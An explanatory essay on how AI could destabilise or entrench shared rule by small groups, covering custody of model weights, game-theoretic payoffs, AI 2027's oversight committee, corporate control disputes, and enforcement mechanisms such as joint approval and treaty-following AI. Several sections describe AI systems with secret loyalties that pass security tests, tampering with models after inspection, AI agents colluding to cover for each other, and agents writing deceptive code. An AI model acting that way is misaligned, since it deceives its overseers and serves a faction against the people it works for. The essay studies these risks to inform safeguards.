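| Part of custody | What the holder can do | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
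| Model weights | Run the model or copy it | The developer, or anyone at all if the developer has published them |
| Computers | Decide how many copies can run | Cloud companies, large developers and some governments |
| Training | Change how the model behaves | The developer's technical staff |
| Written rules of behaviour | Decide whose orders come first when orders conflict | The developer's leaders |
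| Credentials | Give the model orders and see its records | Customers, and the administrators who grant them access |
| Off switch | Stop the model | Whoever runs the computers |

Private companies hold most of these parts today. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which considers what might happen if the US government took over the development of advanced AI, notes that companies do most of this work with minimal oversight. A government that automated its army might give its generals the credentials while a company kept training the models.

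In a fight between partners, some forms of control over the AI systems are worth more than others. A partner who holds only the off switch can stop the others from using the systems, but he can't use them himself. Whoever controls the training can change how the systems respond to everyone's orders, so even the partner who writes the rules depends on him. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI 2027*, a fictional account of very fast AI progress, that a company can train a model to follow written rules but can't check whether the training worked.

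Custody of an AI system is also harder to monitor than control of an army. A partner can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so the others may not notice, whereas a general soon notices if a rival takes over his tank regiment.

### The Soviet nuclear codes in August 1991

The Soviet Union had a similar problem with its nuclear weapons in 1991, when three men had briefcases that connected them to the nuclear command system: President Mikhail Gorbachev, defence minister Dmitry Yazov and the chief of the general staff. On August 18, a group that included Yazov and the head of the KGB confined Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and cut its communications. His briefcase stopped working, and the officers who looked after it took it back to Moscow the next day.

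Gorbachev was still president, but he lost his part in nuclear command because other people controlled his telephone lines. A list of official key holders can therefore omit the people who could cut them off.

The briefcases were not much use to the plotters either. A launch order would have had to pass through several layers of the armed forces, and by some later accounts, the commanders of the missile, air and naval forces had agreed to ignore any order from the plotters to launch. The weapons also couldn't help them govern Moscow. The coup collapsed on August 21, after the forces they had sent to the capital failed to storm the Russian parliament building.

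AI systems could be more useful to someone who seized them, because they could police a city or run a ministry. If that person gave the machines orders directly, there would be no commanders who could agree to ignore him.

### Why the fight comes before the handover

The trio with powers of 3, 4 and 5 holds together because anyone who helps to expel one partner can expect to be next. If one of them gains sole control of an AI force, and his total power is then greater than that of the other two combined, he can rule alone.

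| Who gets the AI force | Combined power of the other two | Force needed to rule alone |
|---|---|---|
| Member 5 | 7 | More than 2 |
| Member 4 | 8 | More than 4 |
| Member 3 | 9 | More than 6 |

The strongest member needs the least help to become a dictator. But a force worth more than 6 would be enough to make any member a dictator, even the weakest, so their original strengths would matter only in the struggle over who gets it.

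That struggle would probably begin before the force was ready. Suppose member 5 heads the army, which will receive an AI force worth 3 in a year. He will then have 8 against the others' combined 7. If member 3 waits, he keeps his 25% share of the spoils for one more year and then gets nothing. If he helps member 4 expel member 5 now, he gets 43% for a year, and then member 4 expels him.

Without the AI force, member 3 would have refused, because he could have kept his 25% indefinitely. With the force coming, he will lose his place whatever he does, so he may as well take the larger share first. Member 4 has even more to gain, since he gets 57% for a year and everything after that. So the two strike before the force arrives.

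Member 5 could try to win over member 3 by proposing that they expel member 4 together, but member 3's share would then be 3/8, or 37.5%, less than member 4 can offer. Member 5 could promise never to use the machines against his partners, but nobody could enforce the promise.

He would do better to accept a force worth no more than 2, which wouldn't let him outweigh the other two. But the other two would have to believe that it would stay that small. Partners can count soldiers and tanks, but a better AI model could make the same drones much more effective overnight.

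Even a small force could upset the group. If member 3 gained an AI force worth 1, he and member 4 would both have 4. Neither could expel the other, so they could safely join up to expel member 5. Real partners are unlikely to be exactly equal, but the example shows that strengthening the weakest partner doesn't necessarily make the group more stable.

All this assumes that the partners recognise the handover before it happens. If they mistake it for a routine purchase of equipment, member 5 may become the sole ruler without a fight. The three would fall out only in the first case, but the trio wouldn't last in either, and both could end with one person in charge of a force that no partner could match.

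### When a surprise attack gets easier

AI could also make partners more likely to attack each other out of fear. In the game of the two generals, a surprise attack succeeds with probability *p*, and a fight reduces each side's payoff by *c*. Sharing power can last only if *c* is greater than 100*p* − 50. The next table shows how sure a general must be that his partner is about to attack before he should attack first.

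| Chance that a surprise attack succeeds (*p*) | A fight costs 20 | A fight costs 10 | A fight costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Over 75% | Over 50% | Any suspicion is enough |
| 60% | Over 50% | Any suspicion is enough | He should always strike |
| 65% | Over 25% | He should always strike | He should always strike |
| 70% | Any suspicion is enough | He should always strike | He should always strike |

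Two fairly small changes can ruin a stable partnership. With *p* at 55% and a cost of 20, a general should hold back even if he thinks his partner will probably attack. If *p* rises to 60% and the cost falls to 10, he should hold back only if he trusts his partner completely.

AI could plausibly make it easier for a general to take his partner by surprise, because he could give orders directly to machines without recruiting other officers first. He would also lose fewer of his own people in a fight. If the general controlled systems that his partner depended on, the partner might hardly be able to fight back.

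Sharing one AI system could be especially dangerous because the winner of a power struggle might get the whole force. When a human commander loses, by contrast, some of his troops may desert or keep fighting.

But AI could also help the defender. If each partner had separate systems that constantly watched the others, surprise might become almost impossible. As *p* falls towards 50%, even small losses from fighting are enough to keep the peace between partners who have some trust in each other. Two automated armies might also do so much damage that neither side wanted to start a war. Which effects would be stronger is hard to predict, and could depend on whether the partners had separate systems or shared one.

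### Suspected secret loyalties

An AI system that several partners appear to control together might secretly serve only one of them. A *secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or faction while appearing to serve others. Forethought considers it one of the main ways a small group could use AI to seize power, and gives the example of military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup.

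The possibility that an AI system is secretly loyal to one partner could damage a partnership even if nobody had ever created such a loyalty. Suppose a general thinks there is a 20% chance that his partner has secretly made their AI force loyal to the partner alone and plans to use it. The general has experts test the system with a method that detects half of all secret loyalties and never raises a false alarm. If they find nothing, the general should still think there is about an 11% chance that his partner has done this.

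Out of 100 such cases, 20 would involve a secret loyalty, and the test would miss ten of them. The other 80 systems would have no secret loyalty and would also pass. The general's clean result is therefore one of 90, ten of which are wrong, and his suspicion falls only from 20% to about 11%. If *p* is 68% and a fight costs 20, he can tolerate a suspicion of at most 10%. He should therefore strike, even though his partner may be innocent and the system has passed its test.

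A second clean test would reduce his suspicion to about 6%, provided that it could detect a hidden loyalty that the first one missed. If both tests would miss the same loyalty, he would learn very little from the second.

An innocent partner would struggle to prove his innocence, because a guilty one would also deny the accusation. The innocent partner could let the general's experts examine everything, but they might use their access to tamper with the system. Governments have the same difficulty in *AI 2027*. American diplomats tell their Chinese counterparts that China's most advanced AI is probably pursuing its own goals, and offer to prove it if they can examine the weights. The Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse.

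The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has written another scenario in which the head of a leading AI company secretly makes its models loyal to himself. Rival executives don't trust him and insist on testing his company's AI with their own. The tests find nothing. The rivals remain suspicious, but government officials attribute their complaints to envy. The rivals are right, but if the executive had been honest, they could have had the same suspicions and test results, and nobody could have shown them they were wrong.

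A formal committee oversees the AI in this scenario too. Its members believe they share power, but the systems serve the executive. So if the partners can't verify what the systems will do, dividing offices and votes might not settle who controls them.

The executive also takes a risk, because he can't inspect the AI's goals any better than his rivals can. The AI Futures Project points out that an AI helping him take over would look the same from outside as one that was using him and would later turn on him. It suggests this danger might deter some people. Its members' estimates of the chance that a chief executive will use AI to become a dictator, assuming AI itself doesn't take over, range from 2% to 20%. They think the chance is higher if small groups are included, but they also suggest powerful AI could leave a would-be dictator with little need for human allies.

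### The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*

The original scenario, published in April 2025, includes a more successful attempt to share control. In November 2027, the American president shuts down the AI projects of the five closest American rivals to OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional main company, and has them sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The company's share of the world's computing power for AI rises from 20% to 50%, and the rivals' leaders get a place in the new project.

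The company's executives and several government officials now have to share control of the most powerful AI in the country. The written rules are vague about whose orders it should follow, though they seem to put the company's leaders at the top. Some of those involved begin to fantasise about taking over the world, perhaps by making the AI secretly loyal to them.

None of the leaders tries to give the AI a secret loyalty. Some have moral objections, and others worry that their allies would lose their nerve and betray them, or that the AI would betray them. They also don't want to deceive the safety researchers whose work may be keeping them alive. And the newest model reasons in readable English, which makes a secret loyalty harder to hide.

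But fear also pushes them towards a power grab. An executive can tell himself that he must act quickly because the president will soon demand the AI's personal loyalty. The president can tell himself that an executive nobody elected already controls the AI. Each can think of his own move as self-defence, like the general who strikes because he expects an attack.

In the fictional scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain's Oversight Committee expands to include five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Every member has to approve changes to the written rules. All members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the records of everyone's conversations with the most powerful models. The aim is to stop any member from using the AI to plot against the others.

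The arrangement gets its first serious test in March 2028, during a presidential election campaign. The AI could be the best campaign adviser in the world, but the members support different candidates, and none of them can consult it in secret. After an argument, they agree to give both major parties the same access. Some act on principle, but the members also know that one of them might go public if the committee favoured a candidate. In September, the president has several allies on the committee and the opposition candidate has few, but enough members still vote to keep the contest fair.

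*AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, but its writers describe it as only one of many possible futures. It can show how a shared arrangement might work, but the committee survives because the writers chose that outcome. Open records would reveal a member who asked the AI for help with a plot, but two members could still make a deal in private conversation.

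The committee's stability doesn't necessarily help everyone else. Disagreements among its members protect the 2028 election, so a committee that agreed about everything might have been more dangerous. In 2029, a tiny group still controls the AI, and even the richest business owners rank below it. The AI Futures Project has since said it doesn't consider this concentration of power desirable.

### Disputes over control of real AI companies

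Founders, directors and officials have already fought over who should control advanced AI. Unlike conspiracies to seize power, these disputes have been lawful, and the people involved could turn to company boards and courts. But they show that partners can worry about who controls an AI system long before it is powerful enough to run a country.

OpenAI's founders had such worries in 2017, two years after they started the organisation. One founder, Elon Musk, wanted control of a proposed profit-making arm. Another, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Musk and Sam Altman that OpenAI was supposed to prevent a dictatorship based on advanced AI, so it would be a mistake to create a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk left the board in 2018.

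On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying it had lost confidence in his leadership. As the board of the non-profit that controlled the company, it had the legal right to do this. But more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned five days later, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

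The directors had authority over the company, but they couldn't train or run its models without the staff. The employees' threat worked because nobody could replace them quickly. If AI had been able to do their work, the directors could have ignored the threat. The employees used their power to save a chief executive from the board that was supposed to supervise him. In another dispute they might have used it to restrain him, but they couldn't do either if their work were automated.

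Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. He had put $38 million into the organisation in its early years, and he accused Altman and his deputy of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He wanted the court to remove Altman from the board and end OpenAI's for-profit status, as the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports.

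On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for two hours, an advisory jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, and Musk announced that he would appeal. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), the jury answered only questions about the deadline, so it never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had broken their promises. Unlike rulers, the founders had a court that could enforce a bargain, but the court didn't settle what they had agreed to.

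The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the company's board but have no financial stake in the company.

The trustees can therefore affect who directs the company, which controls the training and the written rules, but they cannot command the models directly. Their power also depends on courts and on employees who respect the board's decisions, and a ruling group that had seized a state might have neither.

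When one organisation uses an AI system that another makes, the two can disagree about its use, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with the company, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled it a supply-chain risk.

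The Pentagon argued that it couldn't rely on Anthropic because the company might "pull the plug" over its views on AI safety, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic disputed that it could control its models in this way. It also argued that the government could choose not to buy its models if they didn't meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

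Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's decision under two laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one of the designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, treating Anthropic's influence over its own models as a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

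The government's argument was about what a developer might do in the future. A general in a junta could similarly fear a partner who controlled the training of his drones, even if that partner had always kept his word. Removing the partner might not reassure the others, because someone else would then have to control the training.

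## Whether AI could make promises between rulers enforceable

Rulers who share power can't take each other to court, but they might build AI systems that do some of what a court does. If the systems could stop any partner from turning on the others, several people might rule together for a long time. In a scenario from an 80,000 Hours podcast episode with Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher, Americans still vote, but a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. The oligarchs would need some way to make each other keep their agreements.

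No ruling group has yet tried to bind its members with AI. Mathematicians have proved theorems about agreements between computer programs, and researchers have tested AI models in simple games, but no one has tested whether these results apply to rulers.

### Joint approval

The partners could build an AI force that acts on an order only after enough of them approve it, so no member could use it alone in a surprise attack. Forethought recommends a similar arrangement for governments. Several high-ranking officials would have to approve orders to military AI, and judges might have a veto.

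The difficulty is choosing how many approvals to require. Suppose a group has seven members, and each independently approves a sensible order 90% of the time.

| Approvals needed | Chance that a sensible order passes | Members needed to block an order |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.7% | 4 |
| 5 | 97% | 3 |
| 6 | 85% | 2 |
| 7 | 48% | 1 |

If four of the seven members are enough to approve an order, those four can use the force against the other three. If all seven must approve, nobody has to fear the force, but more than half of sensible orders fail, and any member can demand favours for his vote.

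Majority approval could even make a small group less stable. The trio with powers of 3, 4 and 5 holds together because the stronger member of any pair would go on to expel the weaker, so the weaker has reason not to help expel the third. If the three shared an AI force that was much stronger than their own troops and obeyed a majority, two of them could use it to expel the third. Neither could then use it without the other's consent, so the weaker would no longer have to fear being expelled next. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, sharing such a force makes the three exactly equal partners, and a group of three equal partners shrinks to two.

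The approval rule also has to cover changes to the system, because a member who could retrain the force alone could remove the rule. Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of a model, a short code calculated from its weights, as soon as training ends. If the partners each kept a copy of the code and regularly checked the model against it, they would notice any later change. But the checks would miss a secret loyalty trained into the model before the first fingerprint, because the code doesn't show what the developers trained the model to do. Technical staff also retrain copies of models all the time for research, and Forethought warns that this could produce versions that ignore the original rules.

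### Records open to every member

Allies often misjudge a leader because they can't see what he is doing. Open records of how each member uses the AI would help, as they do for the committee in *AI 2027*, but only for systems the members know about.

Research on international agreements suggests how hard it would be to find the others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways for states to check how other states use large numbers of AI chips. Three rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff who agree to interviews, and intelligence agencies. Many of the technical tools still need to be built or stress-tested, so the methods that rely on people could be ready soonest.

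Rulers who had automated their staff would lose much of this help, because they would have few engineers to interview and few people who might report a partner for running a secret copy of the AI. The proposals also deal with thousands of chips running for months, but a plotter might need far fewer to run a stolen model for a week.

Physical inspections can often make up for missing technology, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Partners who lived in the same city could visit each other's data centres more easily than rival states could. But few rulers would know what to look for, and if they sent experts, they would depend on lieutenants again.

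Open records could also help an attacker. A dictator with a full record of his partners' forces would know when they were weak enough to purge.

### Separate systems that inspect each other

If each member had a separate AI force, the members would have no single system to fight over, but they could still attack each other, as in the game of the two generals. In the harshest version, both generals strike and expect 45 each, although sharing power would give them 50 each.

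The result changes if the generals hand the decision to programs that can read each other's code. Suppose each general submits a program that holds back if the other program is an exact copy of it, and otherwise strikes. Both programs hold back, and each general gets 50. If one general instead submits a program that always strikes, the other's program strikes too, and the general who switched gets 45. Neither gains by switching, so they can keep a bargain that promises alone couldn't secure. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that people rely on contracts, treaties and audits because they can't be transparent to each other in the way that programs can.

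Exact copying is fragile, however. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that two slightly different versions of such a program would treat each other as enemies. A sturdier program holds back if it can prove that the other program will hold back. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that two such programs can find the proof and cooperate, even though each is waiting for proof about the other. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues checked this by computer in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). But today's AI models are large neural networks, and Cooper and colleagues think it may be impossible to prove much about what one will do.

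A program could instead simulate the others to see how they behave. But with three partners, if A's program simulates B's and B's strikes, A can't tell whether B is starting a fight or punishing C for starting one, so A doesn't know whom to punish. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same stream of random numbers, which lets them treat the simulations as rounds of one repeated game. They prove that the programs can then sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player more than the worst the others could force on him. These outcomes include very unequal bargains.

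All of this depends on the programs staying as they were when the others read them. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if every player can secretly change what his program does, the agreement achieves nothing that the players couldn't have achieved without it. The two generals would go back to striking. Testing the programs helps only if they can't distinguish a test from a real crisis. *Conditional Recall* (2025) mentions the related danger that someone could modify the code after inspection. A program also wouldn't bind a general who could overrule it at any time.

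Experiments show that current AI can take part in such agreements, at least in games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models 239 programs and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model was right about 88% of the time. They also had AI agents read the code their opponents had used in the previous round, then write programs to play against them. Agents told to deceive wrote misleading code but did not score much better than their opponents.

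*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) used strategies written in plain English, which are closer to a political charter. A language model read each pair of strategies and decided whether one player would share a sum of money with the other or keep it all. In a tournament of nine strategies, the seven that took the other player's strategy into account ranked above "always share" and "always take". But the language model sometimes misread a cooperative strategy as a hostile one.

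A ruler can lose far more than points in a game. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested only pairs of agents. They leave for future work the case of two agents joining forces against a third, which is the main danger in a group of three.

Separate systems could also stop being equal. If one member's AI improved much faster than the others', the other members might no longer understand it well enough to inspect it, and he might soon be able to beat them all. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't crush them if AI gave it a decisive advantage. The country could make sacrifices that make its good intentions believable, or take steps that would make crushing them difficult or impossible. A general in the same position might give his partners some of his computing power before his new model was ready. He would have to do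 it while they could still check what he had kept.

### AI that upholds a charter

The most ambitious arrangement would be AI that enforces the bargain. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states design AI agents to obey their governments except when an order would break an agreed treaty. Partners in power could similarly write a charter that forbids attacks on members, and build AI forces that refuse any order to break it. This would go furthest towards solving the commitment problem, because a partner couldn't use these forces to break his promise even when he would gain by doing so.

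It could also protect honest partners from suspicion. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that AI that pursues only its government's interests might break a treaty without orders. Other states would probably assume the government had ordered it, and an innocent government would struggle to prove otherwise. A general whose drones could attack a partner without orders would have the same trouble.

But someone has to be able to amend the charter, and if two of three members can do it, they can remove the clause that protects the third. Most theorems about program agreements show only that no single player gains by cheating, and *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) explains that players who cheat together may still gain. However, *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) cites a proof that certain kinds of mediator, including some that act on the players' behalf, can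 also make an agreement safe against groups that cheat together. An AI enforcer might be such a mediator, but the members would first have to agree on who built it.

Requiring everyone's consent to an amendment would protect the third member, but would also make mistakes very hard to fix. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI's ability to make firm commitments could leave people without recourse when the stakes are high, and could enable extortion and brinkmanship. For example, a member could program his forces to destroy the capital unless he got a larger share, and then truthfully say that he could no longer call them off.

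The enforcer would also have to interpret the charter. If the charter withdrew protection from any member who plotted against the others, one member could forge evidence of a plot and have the AI remove his rival. Even without forgery, an enforcer that decided 99% of disputes correctly would have a 63% chance of getting at least one of 100 wrong, and one wrong decision could get a member killed. *Treaty-Following AI* discusses special bodies that could settle questions of interpretation, but such a body would be the kind of court that the group's members had been unwilling to live under.

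Someone would also have to maintain the enforcer, repairing its computers and retraining it when circumstances changed, and whoever did this could alter it. The members could require unanimous approval for every repair, but then a member who benefited from a fault could block the fix.

Finally, the members might fight before the system was ready, as they might over any new AI force. A member who expected the charter to fix everyone's share permanently would want to be as strong as possible when it took effect.

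### Who counts as a party

Forethought recommends distributed control, several suppliers and law-following AI to prevent coups. The same measures could make an oligarchy last if only a few insiders adopted them. In a junta, an approval rule like one that stops a president from sending robots against parliament would stop one general from sending them against another, but it wouldn't stop all the generals from agreeing to send them against a crowd.

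If devices like these made a junta as durable as a typical monarchy, it might last about 50 years instead of eight. Nobody knows whether they could, but a group that managed it would have removed the weakness that sceptics count on.

The public might also lose the small benefits it gets from rivalry at the top, such as the Soviet amnesty of 1953. Rulers who were safe from each other would need less support from anyone else.

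Some researchers who study cooperation between AI systems also worry about its effect on outsiders. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that better cooperation between agents can harm people who aren't part of it. Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation in their experiments as a model of collusion, in which AI agents that are supposed to check each other cover for each other instead. The more the programs could learn about each other, the more they cooperated. *Lie detection is best when it's cheap to cooperate* (2026) says better lie detectors could make treaties more robust, but could also make loyalty purges more effective and authoritarian regimes more stable.

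These arrangements could protect the public or only the rulers, depending first on who is included in them. Forethought wants AI projects to share important information with officials, legislators from all major parties, independent auditors and many of their own employees. Some of these people answer to voters or could lose their freedom in a coup, so they have reason to object if the systems threaten the public. In a closed group, every member might benefit from the same abuse.

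The promise to follow the law has the same weakness. If the rulers also write the laws, they can outlaw protests, and law-following AI would have no legal reason to refuse an order to break one up.

Outsiders also need to be able to inspect the systems and amend the rules. Inspection would let them find out whether the charter protects only the people who wrote it, and if it does, they would need the power to change it. They would then need to check that the AI follows the new text rather than the old one. Terrorists could misuse some military AI if everyone had access to it, so Forethought recommends that several government bodies oversee such systems without sharing them widely.

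Once insiders are secure, they have little reason to let outsiders in. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while taking power, though it thinks no one person could remove certain others, such as government oversight. It also argues that even powerful people should want strong protections while they don't yet know who would benefit from a coup. Outsiders probably have the most influence at that stage, because AI companies and governments still need people to build and run the systems.
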